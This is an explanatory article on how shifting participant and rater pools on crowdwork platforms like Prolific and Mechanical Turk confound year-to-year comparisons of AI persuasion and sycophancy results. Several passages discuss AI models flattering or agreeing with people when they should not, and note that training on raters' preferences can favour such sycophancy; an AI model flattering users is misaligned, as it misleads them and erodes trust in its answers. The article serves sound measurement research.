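# Changes over time in the people who judge AI persuasion and flattery

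## How people are used to measure AI persuasion and flattery

AI persuasion is a change in what people think or do that comes from text an AI model has written, usually in conversation. Sycophancy, or flattery, is an AI model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it should not. Researchers cannot fully measure either one by looking at the model alone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. So researchers hire people, mostly through online platforms that pay by the task, and record either how contact with a model changes them or what they think of it.

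A participant is a person whose attitude, belief or behaviour researchers measure after contact with an AI model. A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs, for an evaluation or as training feedback. A participant who has just argued with a chatbot about rail fares becomes a rater when they score it for honesty.

### What researchers measure

Most persuasion studies measure attitude change in a randomised experiment. A person rates their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talks with a model instructed to argue for it, and then answers the same question again. One person's shift is weak evidence of persuasion, because people often give a slightly different answer the second time anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign some people to a control group that receives no persuasion. The persuasive effect is the average shift among people who received the message or had the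 conversation, minus the average shift in the control group, usually given in percentage points. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that talked with the model finishes at 61 while the control group finishes at 52, the effect is 11 minus 2, or 9 points.

Studies differ in what the control group does. In the three large British experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), it had no persuasive conversation. The later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used an active control, a comparison group that has a similar conversation with no attempt to persuade. Its members chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a neutral topic. An active control separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of simply chatting with an AI, which matters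 most when the topic is AI itself. Half the topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a comparison of six models, concerned how chatbots should deal with people, and talking to any chatbot might shift someone's views on that.

Akbulut and colleagues used a much tougher comparison. Their control group turned over information cards that leaned towards one side, just as the model did. The result is an odds ratio showing how much better the model does than the cards. This cannot easily be converted into percentage points against a neutral chat, so two studies can both report "persuasion" while measuring different quantities.

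The second kind of measurement is people's ratings of the model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the quality of an AI's answers from 1 to 7 and to say how likely they were to use the model again. People also rated their trust in the model on a separate scale from 0 to 7, which covered qualities such as truthfulness and dependability. Akbulut and colleagues had people rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed or disagreed that the model was knowledgeable, objective or helpful.

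These scales are easy to add to any study, but they have no fixed reference point. A trust rating of 5 depends on what the person expects of a chatbot, which depends on the chatbots they have used. People are also bad at noticing flattery. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model instructed to take their side, and others with a model instructed to find fault with them. Both groups described the AI as objective or fair about equally often. A low flattery score may therefore mean that the model did not flatter people or that they did not notice.

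In the remaining method, a rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which raters preferred its answer. Developers also use raters' choices to train chatbots. They fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters would pick, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

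Attitude change can be used in training in a similar way. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations from their first study to predict which replies would change people's attitudes most. In the later studies, this model chose the chatbot's replies from a dozen or more candidates, so the earlier participants' reactions influenced what later participants read.

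### One participant's session

The participant pool is the set of people a platform or laboratory can recruit from at a given time, and each study includes only those who turn up. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared chatbots with human persuaders, recruited people in Britain through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with people willing to take part in studies for money. The listing paid about £12 an hour, and participants joined during one of the four-hour windows in which the researchers ran live conversations. A year later, the same study could draw different people. Some may have joined or left the site, better-paid work may compete for their time, and a reworded listing may attract people who like arguing about politics or put them off.

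She reads a consent form, but these researchers did not tell her whether her partner would be a human or an AI. Studies vary a lot in what they disclose. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants knew in advance that they would have a persuasive dialogue with an AI system. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants, chosen at random, were warned about the AI and others were not. What participants are told can directly affect their suspicion, which is their belief that a text or partner is AI, or that it is trying to influence them. She also arrives with some suspicion already, which may differ from what someone like her would have brought a year earlier.

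People then complete a screening task, which GPT-4 grades to keep out those who make no effort. Replacing GPT-4 with a stricter or more lenient grader would admit different people even if the task stayed the same. Screening can exclude many people. Cheng and colleagues needed people who could recall a personal conflict very similar to one of four examples, and more than half of their recruits did not get past this step.

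She now rates three statements about a policy from 0 to 100, and the software randomly assigns her a partner. They take turns typing for two to ten exchanges, and a typical conversation lasts about 15 minutes. The researchers have disabled copying and pasting to prevent AI assistance, which is a participant's use of a chatbot to produce answers that were meant to be their own. This also stops a human persuader from pasting in a chatbot's arguments. Small features of the chat window matter at this stage, such as how fast replies appear and how long they are. The news also matters, because a policy that few people had heard of one autumn may be a party's main promise by the next, and people who have already made up their minds are harder to persuade.

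After the conversation, the participant rates the same three statements again, scores her partner on qualities such as the strength of its arguments and how human it seemed, and gets paid. In three of the four experiments, she could return for another session on a different issue. The researchers sensibly adjusted their analysis for the number of earlier conversations each person had had in these experiments, but they could not count any she may have had with chatbots for other laboratories.

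Many studies end with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they were really doing. Cheng and colleagues told everyone in their live study whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing model. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. Research ethics rightly calls for this, but it also means that people return to the participant pool knowing that a friendly chatbot in a study may be following instructions. Someone who has been through several debriefings has therefore had some training for later experiments, even though debriefings aren't designed for that purpose.

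### The platforms

Amazon Mechanical Turk came first, launching in 2005 as a marketplace for small paid tasks. It supplied human labour to both research and AI projects, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The site's help pages gave "requesters", who posted the work, 30 days to decide whether to approve it. Workers built up approval records, which researchers used to screen participants. Kauffman, a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one time. She and many others relied on the site as a full-time job, so a participant in a psychology study could be someone who had already done dozens of tasks that day.

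Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Researchers who measured a model's effect on people there can't repeat the study with the same pool of participants.

Many academics had already moved to Prolific. Its co-founder, Dr Bradley, told Times Higher Education in *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* that the aim was to reach beyond the usual student samples at a price a PhD researcher could afford. Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*, a page for prospective customers, advertises more than 200,000 active participants, over 300 filters for choosing among them, a minimum rate of pay, and complete results in about two hours on average. Researchers pay each participant for a response and pay Prolific a fee. Another service, CloudResearch, began as an add-on to Mechanical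 Turk that aimed to improve the quality of its data.

Most studies of AI persuasion depend on sites such as Prolific because measuring a persuasive effect of a few points takes hundreds or thousands of people, more than a university department can recruit from its students. Live conversations between two people also require both to be online at once. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites this as its reason for recruiting on Prolific instead of among undergraduates. The platforms also let researchers contact the same people months later to test whether an effect has lasted.

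Researchers often add that Prolific's data are better, and some evidence supports this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of AI assistance far more often on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific in the summer of 2025. An older comparison of five platforms also favoured Prolific, but *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd workers and misinformation, notes that it was written by people at Prolific, who first ran CloudResearch with its recommended quality filters switched off. CloudResearch's data improved when the filters were on. Knowing which platform a study used is therefore not enough to know who took part, because the platform's settings also affect that.

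The same pool can supply both participants and raters. Prolific sells preference data and human feedback to AI developers (Prolific, *The human intelligence layer for frontier AI*). In a company post, *Product Updates*, Sinha (2025) describes a year's work that ran from surveys about breakfast to evaluations of AI models. A person may choose the better of two chatbot answers and be the subject of a persuasion experiment on the same day.

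### Participant drift

Participant drift is a change over time in how the people in a study respond to the same AI output under the same procedure. It can happen because individuals change, for instance by growing warier of chatbots or more used to them. It can also happen when no individual changes but the pool comes to include different people, which is called composition change.

Drift is easy to confuse with random variation. Two samples drawn from the same pool on the same day will give slightly different averages because they include different people. That variation shrinks as samples grow, and the margin of error that researchers report with a result is meant to account for it. Larger samples do not reduce drift. Testing ten thousand participants in 2026 will measure the people of 2026 very precisely but give no information about how the people of 2024 would have answered. Rewording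 a consent form or introducing a new screening task is a separate problem, because it changes the procedure, but it can shift a result just as much.

The cleanest way to detect a real change in a model's persuasiveness is to test both versions at once. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o in a single study and found the newer one clearly more persuasive. Participants were randomly assigned to a release, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap. If one team had tested the old release in 2024 and another had tested the new one in 2025, the same gap could also have come from differences between the participants. Giving each study its own control group would not have ruled this out, because a control group shows what people do without persuasion, not how easily they are persuaded.

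Developers publish such results model by model, so anyone who wants to know whether newer models influence people more will eventually make the weaker kind of comparison, between this year's figure and an older one. The manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3, the document released with that model, draw on work by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues give a reason for caution about such comparisons, although their evidence concerns place, not time. With one model and nearly the same procedure, results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States, so the figures depended on the people as well as the model.

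Raters pose a further difficulty because their choices shape the next model. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that wrote them, and they warn that training on such preferences can favour sycophancy. If raters tire of praise over the years, models trained on their choices may come to flatter less, even if no developer intended it. If raters come to expect praise, the models may flatter more. Either would be a real change in the models, caused by an earlier change in the raters.

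## Work out what a change between two studies can mean

If a new model scores 10 points this year and its predecessor scored 10 points two years ago, models may still have become more persuasive, because the two models were persuading different people. Some notation makes the possibilities easier to list.

### The model part and the people part

Let E(m, t) stand for the persuasive effect of model m on the people available at time t, measured with the same procedure every time. Someone who subtracts an old model's published figure from a new model's figure gets the observed change:

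E(new, later) − E(old, earlier)

Now bring in a third quantity, E(old, later), which is the effect the old model would have if researchers ran it again on today's participants. The observed change is the sum of two parts:

- Model part: E(new, later) − E(old, later)
- People part: E(old, later) − E(old, earlier)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any models and any people. But two published figures don't include E(old, later), and without it nobody can tell how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the people.

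The part of a change that comes from people includes composition change and any change in how individuals respond. *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation* (2025) makes a similar division for medical treatments. Under its assumptions, a treatment's effect can change over the years only because a different mix of people receives it or because the treatment itself works better or worse. An unaltered old model still produces the same kind of text, so if it works less well on the same mix of people, they must be responding differently.

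A change in the mix of people studied can, by itself, greatly change a study's result. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) describes an example from health policy. Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, had a clear positive effect on doctor visits in 2009, but the estimates for later years were not statistically significant. The groups with larger effects had become a smaller share of the people studied.

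The effect of a changed procedure can count towards either part. If the later study uses a new chat window for both models, any effect of the window counts towards the people part. If it uses the new window only for the new model, that effect counts towards the model part and makes the new model look better or worse than it is.

The split could also go through E(new, earlier), the effect the new model would have had on the earlier participants, but nobody can measure that. The new model did not exist then, and those people have since read the news, used other chatbots or left the platform. So the model part compares the two models only for today's participants, and the difference could have been larger or smaller for the earlier pool. For example, a new model that cites many statistics might have beaten its predecessor by 5 points among earlier participants, who found this impressive, but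 by only 3 among today's, who have seen it many times.

Estimating a treatment's effect at a time when nobody tested it requires an assumption linking how the effects of different treatments change over time. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) proves, for experiments in general, that without such an assumption the data fit any value for the missing effect. In its simplest form, the paper's own assumption is that time multiplies every effect by the same factor.

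Suppose the old model's effect fell from 10 points to 7 and the new model scores 10 today. If every effect shrank by 30% over time, the new model would have scored about 14.3 with the earlier pool. If every effect fell by 3 points instead, it would have scored 13. We can't tell from these three figures which is right. Parikh and colleagues also tried their method on real headline tests from the website Upworthy, where they could check estimates for other months against the actual results. For one pair of headline types, the estimates followed the true effects closely (a correlation of 0.97), but for another pair they moved in the opposite direction (−0.87). This is a good reason to settle for estimating the model's part of the change among today's people only.

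### Masking and mimicry

A change in the people can hide a real change in the model (masking) or look like one (mimicry). All the numbers in this table are invented and are in percentage points.

| Invented case | Old model, earlier | New model, later | Old model re-run, later | Observed change | Model part | People part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, people harder to persuade | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
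| Mimicry, people harder to persuade | 10 | 7 | 7 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Mimicry, people easier to persuade | 10 | 13 | 13 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Masking, people easier to persuade | 10 | 10 | 13 | 0 | −3 | +3 |

In the top row, the new model is 3 points more persuasive than the last one among people recruited today, but the developer would report that it is no more persuasive because the public has become harder to persuade. In the second row, the same change in the public makes an unchanged model look less persuasive, and a developer might wrongly credit its safety training.

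People can also become easier to persuade. They might come to trust chatbots after using them every day, or the pool might gain people who have no firm view on the topic. In the third row, this makes AI seem more persuasive even though the models haven't improved. In the last row, a developer has made its model less persuasive but sees no sign of it in the results.

The top and bottom rows contain the same two published figures, 10 then and 10 now, but the new model is 3 points more persuasive than the old one in one row and 3 points less persuasive in the other. Only the re-run would show which case is true.

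Someone who only wants to know how far a model can move people today needs E(new, later) and can ignore the old study. The split is needed for claims about a trend, such as that models are becoming more persuasive or that a safety measure worked.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two GPT-4o releases and found that the part of the change due to the model was 3.5 points in favour of the newer release. If researchers had instead compared the newer release with a 2024 figure for the older one, and the older one's effect had fallen by 3.5 points since then, the comparison would have shown no improvement.

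### What a control group removes

A control group lets researchers subtract shifts that would have happened without any persuasion. In an invented study, the control group moves 2 points towards a policy between the first and second question and the persuaded group moves 12, so the effect of the persuasion is 10 points. Researchers repeat the study a year later, when the policy is in the news. The control group moves 5 points and the persuaded group 15. The effect is still 10 points, because both groups moved 3 points more than before.

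Now suppose instead that people have become more resistant to the persuasion itself. The control group moves 2 points, as in the earlier study, but the persuaded group moves only 9, so the effect has fallen to 7 points. A weaker model would have produced the same figures, and the control group's result can't show which explanation is right because its members were not exposed to the persuasion.

News can also change opinions before a study begins, and a control group does not fully correct for that either. Suppose 50% of people support a policy and a conversation with the model doubles the odds of support. Support rises to about 67%, a gain of 17 points. If news has already raised support to 80%, doubling the odds raises it to about 89%, a gain of 9 points. Both experiments are sound, because the two groups within each study start with the same level of support. But the effect nearly halves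 in percentage points while staying the same as an odds ratio, the measure Akbulut and colleagues report.

Drug researchers know this problem from platform trials, which add new drugs to a trial that is already running. They would like to compare a newly added drug with control patients recruited before it joined, because the trial would then take less time and need fewer patients. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) examines a standard correction for the passage of time. The correction gives unbiased results when time changes every group's outcomes by the same amount on the scale used in the analysis. If time affects the groups differently, though, the correction can make an ineffective drug look effective.

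A more ambitious approach uses changes in the control group to estimate how much the persuasive effect has changed. Parikh and colleagues tested a method of this kind in simulations. It was precise when time scaled all outcomes equally. When time affected each treatment differently, the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect, whether the sample size was 600 or 4,800. Larger samples only narrowed the intervals around the wrong answer. Growing wariness of chatbots would be this sort of change, because it affects people who talk to a persuasive chatbot but not a control group that never talks to one.

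### Human persuaders as a yardstick

Another approach is to report how far the AI beats human persuaders, in the hope that any change in the audience affects both and cancels out. In an invented example, the AI moves people by 10 points and humans move them by 6, a lead of 4. If people later become harder to persuade and both effects fall by 3 points, the lead is still 4. If both fall by 30%, to 7 and 4.2, the lead shrinks to 2.8, although the AI is still about 1.7 times as persuasive as the humans. If people grow resistant only to AI, as some experiments discussed later suggest they can, the AI's effect might fall to 7 while the humans' stays at 6, which cuts the lead to 1. A change in the audience therefore leaves the difference the same only if both effects change by the same number of points, and the ratio the same only if both change by the same proportion.

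A change in the pool's composition can have the same result even if no one becomes more resistant. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 points among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). If more people in a later pool already agreed, the same AI would probably have a smaller lead over the same human persuaders.

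The human persuaders can change too. In the same experiments, the AI outperformed randomly chosen Prolific workers by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6. Two studies that compare AI with "humans" may have hired people of very different ability, and the ability of ordinary platform workers may also change over time.

A recorded advertisement stays the same from year to year. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a new round that three of the same researchers ran in August 2025 with newer models. This time the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos.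 On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a human video.

The minimum wage, the second topic in the new round, shows how much a result can depend on who takes part. A technical fault replaced the human advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the 9.7-point effect from their earlier study. Both samples came from Prolific, months apart. The later participants were slightly younger (an average of 39.7 years, against 41.0), more of them were women (62% against 57%), and they differed in party and presidential vote. The researchers called these differences small, but when they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the later ones, the advertisement's estimated effect fell to 5.9 points.

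That adjustment in effect estimates E(advertisement, later) without showing the advertisement to anyone new. It puts the people part at −3.8 points, though the original 9.7 has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With the chatbots at 13.6 points, their lead over the advertisement is 3.9 points before the adjustment and 7.7 after it, so the choice of audience nearly doubles the lead. The method can correct only for the ten characteristics that both surveys recorded. It would miss a general change in attitudes to political advertising among people of the same age, sex and politics.

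Chen and colleagues concluded in 2026 that recent gains in the models' general capabilities had made them substantially more persuasive, and they may be right. On the tuition question, the human videos raised support by about 13 points in both rounds. This is weak evidence against the idea that people had simply become easier to persuade, because the first video lasted three minutes and the second 43 seconds. The chatbots also had new instructions and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, up from about 260 in the earlier tuition experiment. The researchers did not run Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet again in August, so the rise combines any effects of changes in the models, the people and the procedure.

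Grok 4 was tested in both August and November 2025. Its effect fell from 18.8 points to 12.0 on tuition and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage. These drops don't isolate the effect of a change in the people, because the task had changed. In August the chatbots argued one fixed side of each issue to everyone, while in November they argued against whatever each participant already believed.

### The rising line in the 2025 meta-analysis

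A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, so it is an obvious place to look for a trend. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes divided by the spread of individual outcomes (the standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size. Overall, g was 0.02, so AI and humans were about equally persuasive.

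To look for change over time, they ordered the studies by year and recalculated the overall estimate as they added each one. With only the studies from 2021 and 2022, AI did somewhat worse than humans. As they added the studies from 2024 and 2025, the estimate rose to about zero, leaning slightly positive. Each estimate averages all the studies up to that date, so it changes less than the results of the studies themselves. If early studies averaged −0.1 and later ones with equal total weight averaged +0.1, the final estimate would be zero.

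Hölbling and colleagues suggested that the rise may reflect how researchers used the models rather than better models, because recent studies more often had live conversations and personalised arguments. In their table, all five estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from studies in which people read a single message, while five of the seven estimates for later models come from conversations. When the researchers adjusted for format and topic, the GPT-3 family came out ahead of the GPT-4 family by 0.22. The analysis estimated five differences from only 12 data points, and the researchers warned that it might be fitting noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models, but it shows how easily their apparent ranking can flip.

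The participants changed as well. All seven estimates for the GPT-4 and Claude models used people from Prolific. Of the five for the GPT-3 family, two used Amazon Mechanical Turk, one used a survey panel called Lucid and two used Prolific. About three-quarters of the participants in the GPT-3 comparisons came from Mechanical Turk or Lucid. Hölbling and colleagues recorded where each study recruited, but they tested only model, format and topic as explanations.

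People on the same platform would have changed too. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so participants before then had never used it, while many in 2025 would have used it often.

Because each estimate compares AI with humans, a change that affected both equally, in units of g, would have cancelled out. The move to Prolific could still have affected the line if people there respond differently to AI arguments relative to human ones. It could also have affected the line by changing the standard deviation, which the lead is divided by to get g. In an invented example, AI leads humans by 3 points in two pools. If opinions in one pool have a standard deviation of 30 points, g is 0.10. If opinions in the other are more uniform, with a standard deviation of 20 points, g is 0.15, which makes AI's lead look 50% larger even though it is 3 points in both pools.

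There is no evidence that the change of platform caused the rise, and 12 estimates are too few to tell whether it did. The estimates that match most closely on platform and format are two for GPT-3-family models and two for GPT-4, all from Prolific participants who read a single message. But the GPT-3-family estimates concern policy issues and the GPT-4 estimates concern health, so they differ in more than the model.

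Plotting studies by publication date can put participants in the wrong year. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes one of the seven studies, which tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on Americans in late 2022. The journal article appeared in 2025, so sorting by publication date would place people from 2022 among those from 2025. Hölbling and colleagues seem to have avoided this mistake, since their line begins in 2021 although they searched only for papers published after December 2022.

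Two of the three researchers, Maier and Feuerriegel, later helped build an AI system that carries out meta-analyses by itself. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave it nearly the same question, and it produced a higher overall estimate, 0.143, from 20 results in eight studies. Five of those studies were already in the 2025 analysis. One of the others measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them, and the team counted its inclusion as a mistake. The system also drew a cumulative line, which the paper presents as evidence of how AI's persuasive power grew as the models improved. That reading omits the caution of the 2025 analysis, even though each study added to such a line has its own format and participants as well as its own model.

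## Record who is in the pool

Researchers can sometimes rerun an old model, but they can't bring back the people who first talked to it, so they have to rely on what the first team recorded about those people. Chen and colleagues could adjust their old advertisement's effect for a new audience only because both of their surveys had recorded the same ten characteristics.

People join and leave a platform's pool by choice, but the platform also changes the pool by admitting people from its waiting list or removing accounts it suspects of cheating. Researchers then set rules for which members may take part, and the time of day a study opens affects who sees it first.

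### What to write down

The time of day a survey opens can affect the mix of nationalities in its sample more than the number of active workers in each country does. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada on 28 July 2026, without setting quotas. Prolific had almost twice as many active workers in the United States as in Britain, yet 71% of the sample was British and only 24% American. The researchers give the launch time as part of the reason, since the survey opened during the British morning, when most Americans were asleep. The same survey opened in the British evening might get a mostly American sample.

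Spreading recruitment over several times of day reduces this problem. In June 2026, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (*Hybrid Panels*, 2026) opened about 300 places in a German survey at each of four times: a weekday morning, a weekday evening, noon on a public holiday and a weekend morning. A later team can copy that schedule only if the first team published it.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Platform | Its name, any quality filters switched on, any help from its staff with recruitment |
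| Dates and hours | When each batch opened and closed, with the time zone |
| Country | The country people report, and the one their internet connection points to |
| Demographics | Age, sex, education and politics, asked in the same words each time |
| Approval rules | The minimum share of past work approved, the minimum or maximum number of past studies |
| Experience | The number of earlier studies, the date of joining, any earlier persuasive conversations with AI |
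| AI use | Which chatbots people use, how often, and since when |
| Listing | Title, description and pay, with the date of any change |

Questions about AI use should cover more than ChatGPT. In a second part of their study, Sehgal and colleagues found that 76.5% of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly also used another AI service more than once a month. If a survey asked only about ChatGPT, someone who had moved entirely to Claude or Gemini would appear never to use AI.

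### Mechanical Turk in 2018 and 2020

In the summer of 2018, researchers using Amazon Mechanical Turk began to find nonsense in their data, which many blamed on bots. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers soon traced the problem to people abroad who were taking surveys meant for Americans. These people hid their location behind virtual private servers, rented computers that make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

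Kennedy and colleagues then checked 38 surveys they had run since 2013, with nearly 25,000 respondents in total. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a disguised or foreign connection. The figure had already passed 15% in April 2015, when nobody was complaining. The team could measure this years later because it had kept respondents' IP addresses.

These respondents also made experimental effects look smaller. In a survey that August, 576 people judged the character of individuals in short descriptions, which came in ten versions. The 96 people with suspect connections responded to the differences between versions about 28% as strongly as everyone else. Including them shrank the estimated effects by about 13%. A similar loss in a persuasion study would turn an effect of 10 points into 8.7, making the model look less persuasive.

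Respondents' answers about themselves were weak evidence of who they were or whether they lived in the United States. Party and political ideology had a correlation of 0.86 among valid respondents, but only 0.45 among those with disguised connections. The latter group scored only a little worse on four questions about American politics, but took an average of 135 seconds to answer them, compared with 30 for valid respondents, probably because many were looking up the answers.

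Approval rules may have mattered too. The August survey required at least 100 completed tasks, and about 17% of its respondents had suspect connections. A survey three weeks later dropped that requirement, and the share was about 26%. The second survey also paid $2.00 instead of $0.75, so the rule change may not fully explain the difference. A later reader would want to know about both changes.

Chmielewski and Kucker compared four waves of Mechanical Turk data from before, during and after the summer of 2018. More people failed the checks for careless answers, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening the data reduced these problems. But screening also changes who is in the sample, so a laboratory that started screening in late 2018 might have measured larger effects without changing the treatment.

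*The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2021) cites evidence that new workers arrived on Mechanical Turk in March 2020, making samples less attentive but more diverse and closer to the American population. CloudResearch's data showed stable demographics on the platform overall, but also signs of greater diversity among newcomers. Both findings can be right, because the people who take part in a particular study are only some of the platform's members.

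Demand also rose sharply. Lucid, the survey marketplace that supplied some of the early AI persuasion studies, sold about 729,000 completed responses to academics in 2019 and nearly 2.2 million in 2020. Its suppliers struggled to find enough new people.

Between March and July 2020, Peyton and colleagues used Lucid to run 33 replications of 12 older experiments. Nearly all the results pointed the same way as the originals, and in those that did, the effects averaged 73% of their original size. Replications often find smaller effects than the originals, partly because journals prefer large effects, but other teams had already repeated most of these experiments and found larger effects than this. Peyton and colleagues suspected that inattention had reduced the effects. Although they had set quotas to match the census, they could not tell whether less attentive people had joined the pool, which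 would be a change in its composition, or the same people had stopped concentrating.

### Prolific in 2021

Prolific reported that a teenager's TikTok video recommending the site as a way to earn money went viral on 24 July 2021, and that about 30,000 people signed up, most of them women in their twenties (Charalambides, 2021, *We recently went viral on TikTok*). Prolific had not been balancing its samples by age or sex, so researchers who wanted equal numbers of men and women had to ask for them.

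Women had been giving about 50% of the responses on the platform. The company's co-founder, quoted in Futurism, said the share rose as high as 75% for a few days and then fell to about 60%. He also estimated that the video had disrupted about 4,600 studies, a third of those active at the time, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021). He thought the vast majority of them could be saved.

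A persuasion study run on 20 July and again on 27 July, with the same listing, pay and rules, could have reached two quite different groups of people. If young women responded to the model differently from the people they had displaced, the model would have looked more or less persuasive the second time. Sex and age are easy to check because most studies ask about them, but few researchers would have noticed if the video had appealed mainly to people who loved chatbots or to people who hated them.

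Prolific refunded its fees for studies in which fewer than a quarter of participants were men. It also let researchers avoid the newcomers by filtering on the date people had joined or, with an existing filter, on how many studies they had completed. Charalambides warned that either filter could affect how naive a sample was, meaning how little its members knew about experiments. Researchers who used these filters to keep the young women out would have been choosing more experienced people.

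### The pools in 2025 and 2026

Most research on AI persuasion has used people in the United States and Britain, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so those two pools matter most. Sehgal and colleagues report these numbers of active Prolific workers for their July 2026 comparison:

| Country | Active workers |
|---|---|
| United States | 101,954 |
| Britain | 53,504 |
| Canada | 12,785 |

The number of "active" participants depends on how recently someone must have taken part to qualify. The total is also a poor guide to turnover. Prolific's *How politically persuasive can AI be?* (2024) advertised more than 200,000 active respondents in October 2024, and Prolific's recruitment page gives the same round figure, but many of the people counted could have changed since then.

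Filters shrink these pools quickly. Romberg and colleagues invited everyone on Prolific who lived in Germany and spoke fluent German. There were 6,032 such people, and 1,201 of them completed the survey within a week. If a second study drew 1,201 people at random from the same pool, about 240 would be in both studies. The real overlap would probably be larger, because the people who take part most often are the most likely to take part again.

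By 2026 the pool also included many regular AI users. In September, Sehgal and colleagues asked 500 of their survey participants about ChatGPT, and 63.4% said they used it at least weekly, with 32.2% using it at least daily.

The platform can also enlarge a pool for a customer. *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026) describes a British study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Prolific's British pool wasn't big enough, so the company let in people from its waiting list. Over nine weeks, its staff also sent participants targeted messages, advertised the study and adjusted the study's description depending on how recruitment was going that day.

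These measures are reasonable for filling a very large study, but they may make people recruited in the ninth week different from those recruited in the first. The next researcher to use the pool will also be drawing on people who joined because of someone else's experiment.

### Experienced participants

Researchers worried about "professional participants" long before chatbots. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of Mechanical Turk workers who had often seen the same reasoning test, uses the phrase for people who take part in a great many studies. Experience matters most when an experiment depends on surprise. Someone who remembers a trick question no longer has to work it out, and someone who remembers a debriefing may be on guard. Kennedy and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Chandler and colleagues to warn that overused experimental designs may not replicate well on Mechanical Turk.

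Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, estimated that Mechanical Turk had at least 250,000 workers worldwide and found that a large majority of its American workers were new each year. They blamed the shortage of naive participants mainly on how researchers used the site. For example, requiring workers to have hundreds of approved tasks keeps most newcomers out.

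Prolific samples can lean towards experienced people even when a study sets no minimum approval rate. Sehgal and colleagues set none, yet people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three countries compared with the active pool.

For some participants, a persuasion experiment is one study among hundreds. The 408 ChatGPT users whose records Sehgal and colleagues examined had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of nearly 1,750 each. That count includes studies they abandoned or were screened out of, and the researchers had looked for experienced workers, so the typical Prolific member has surely done fewer.

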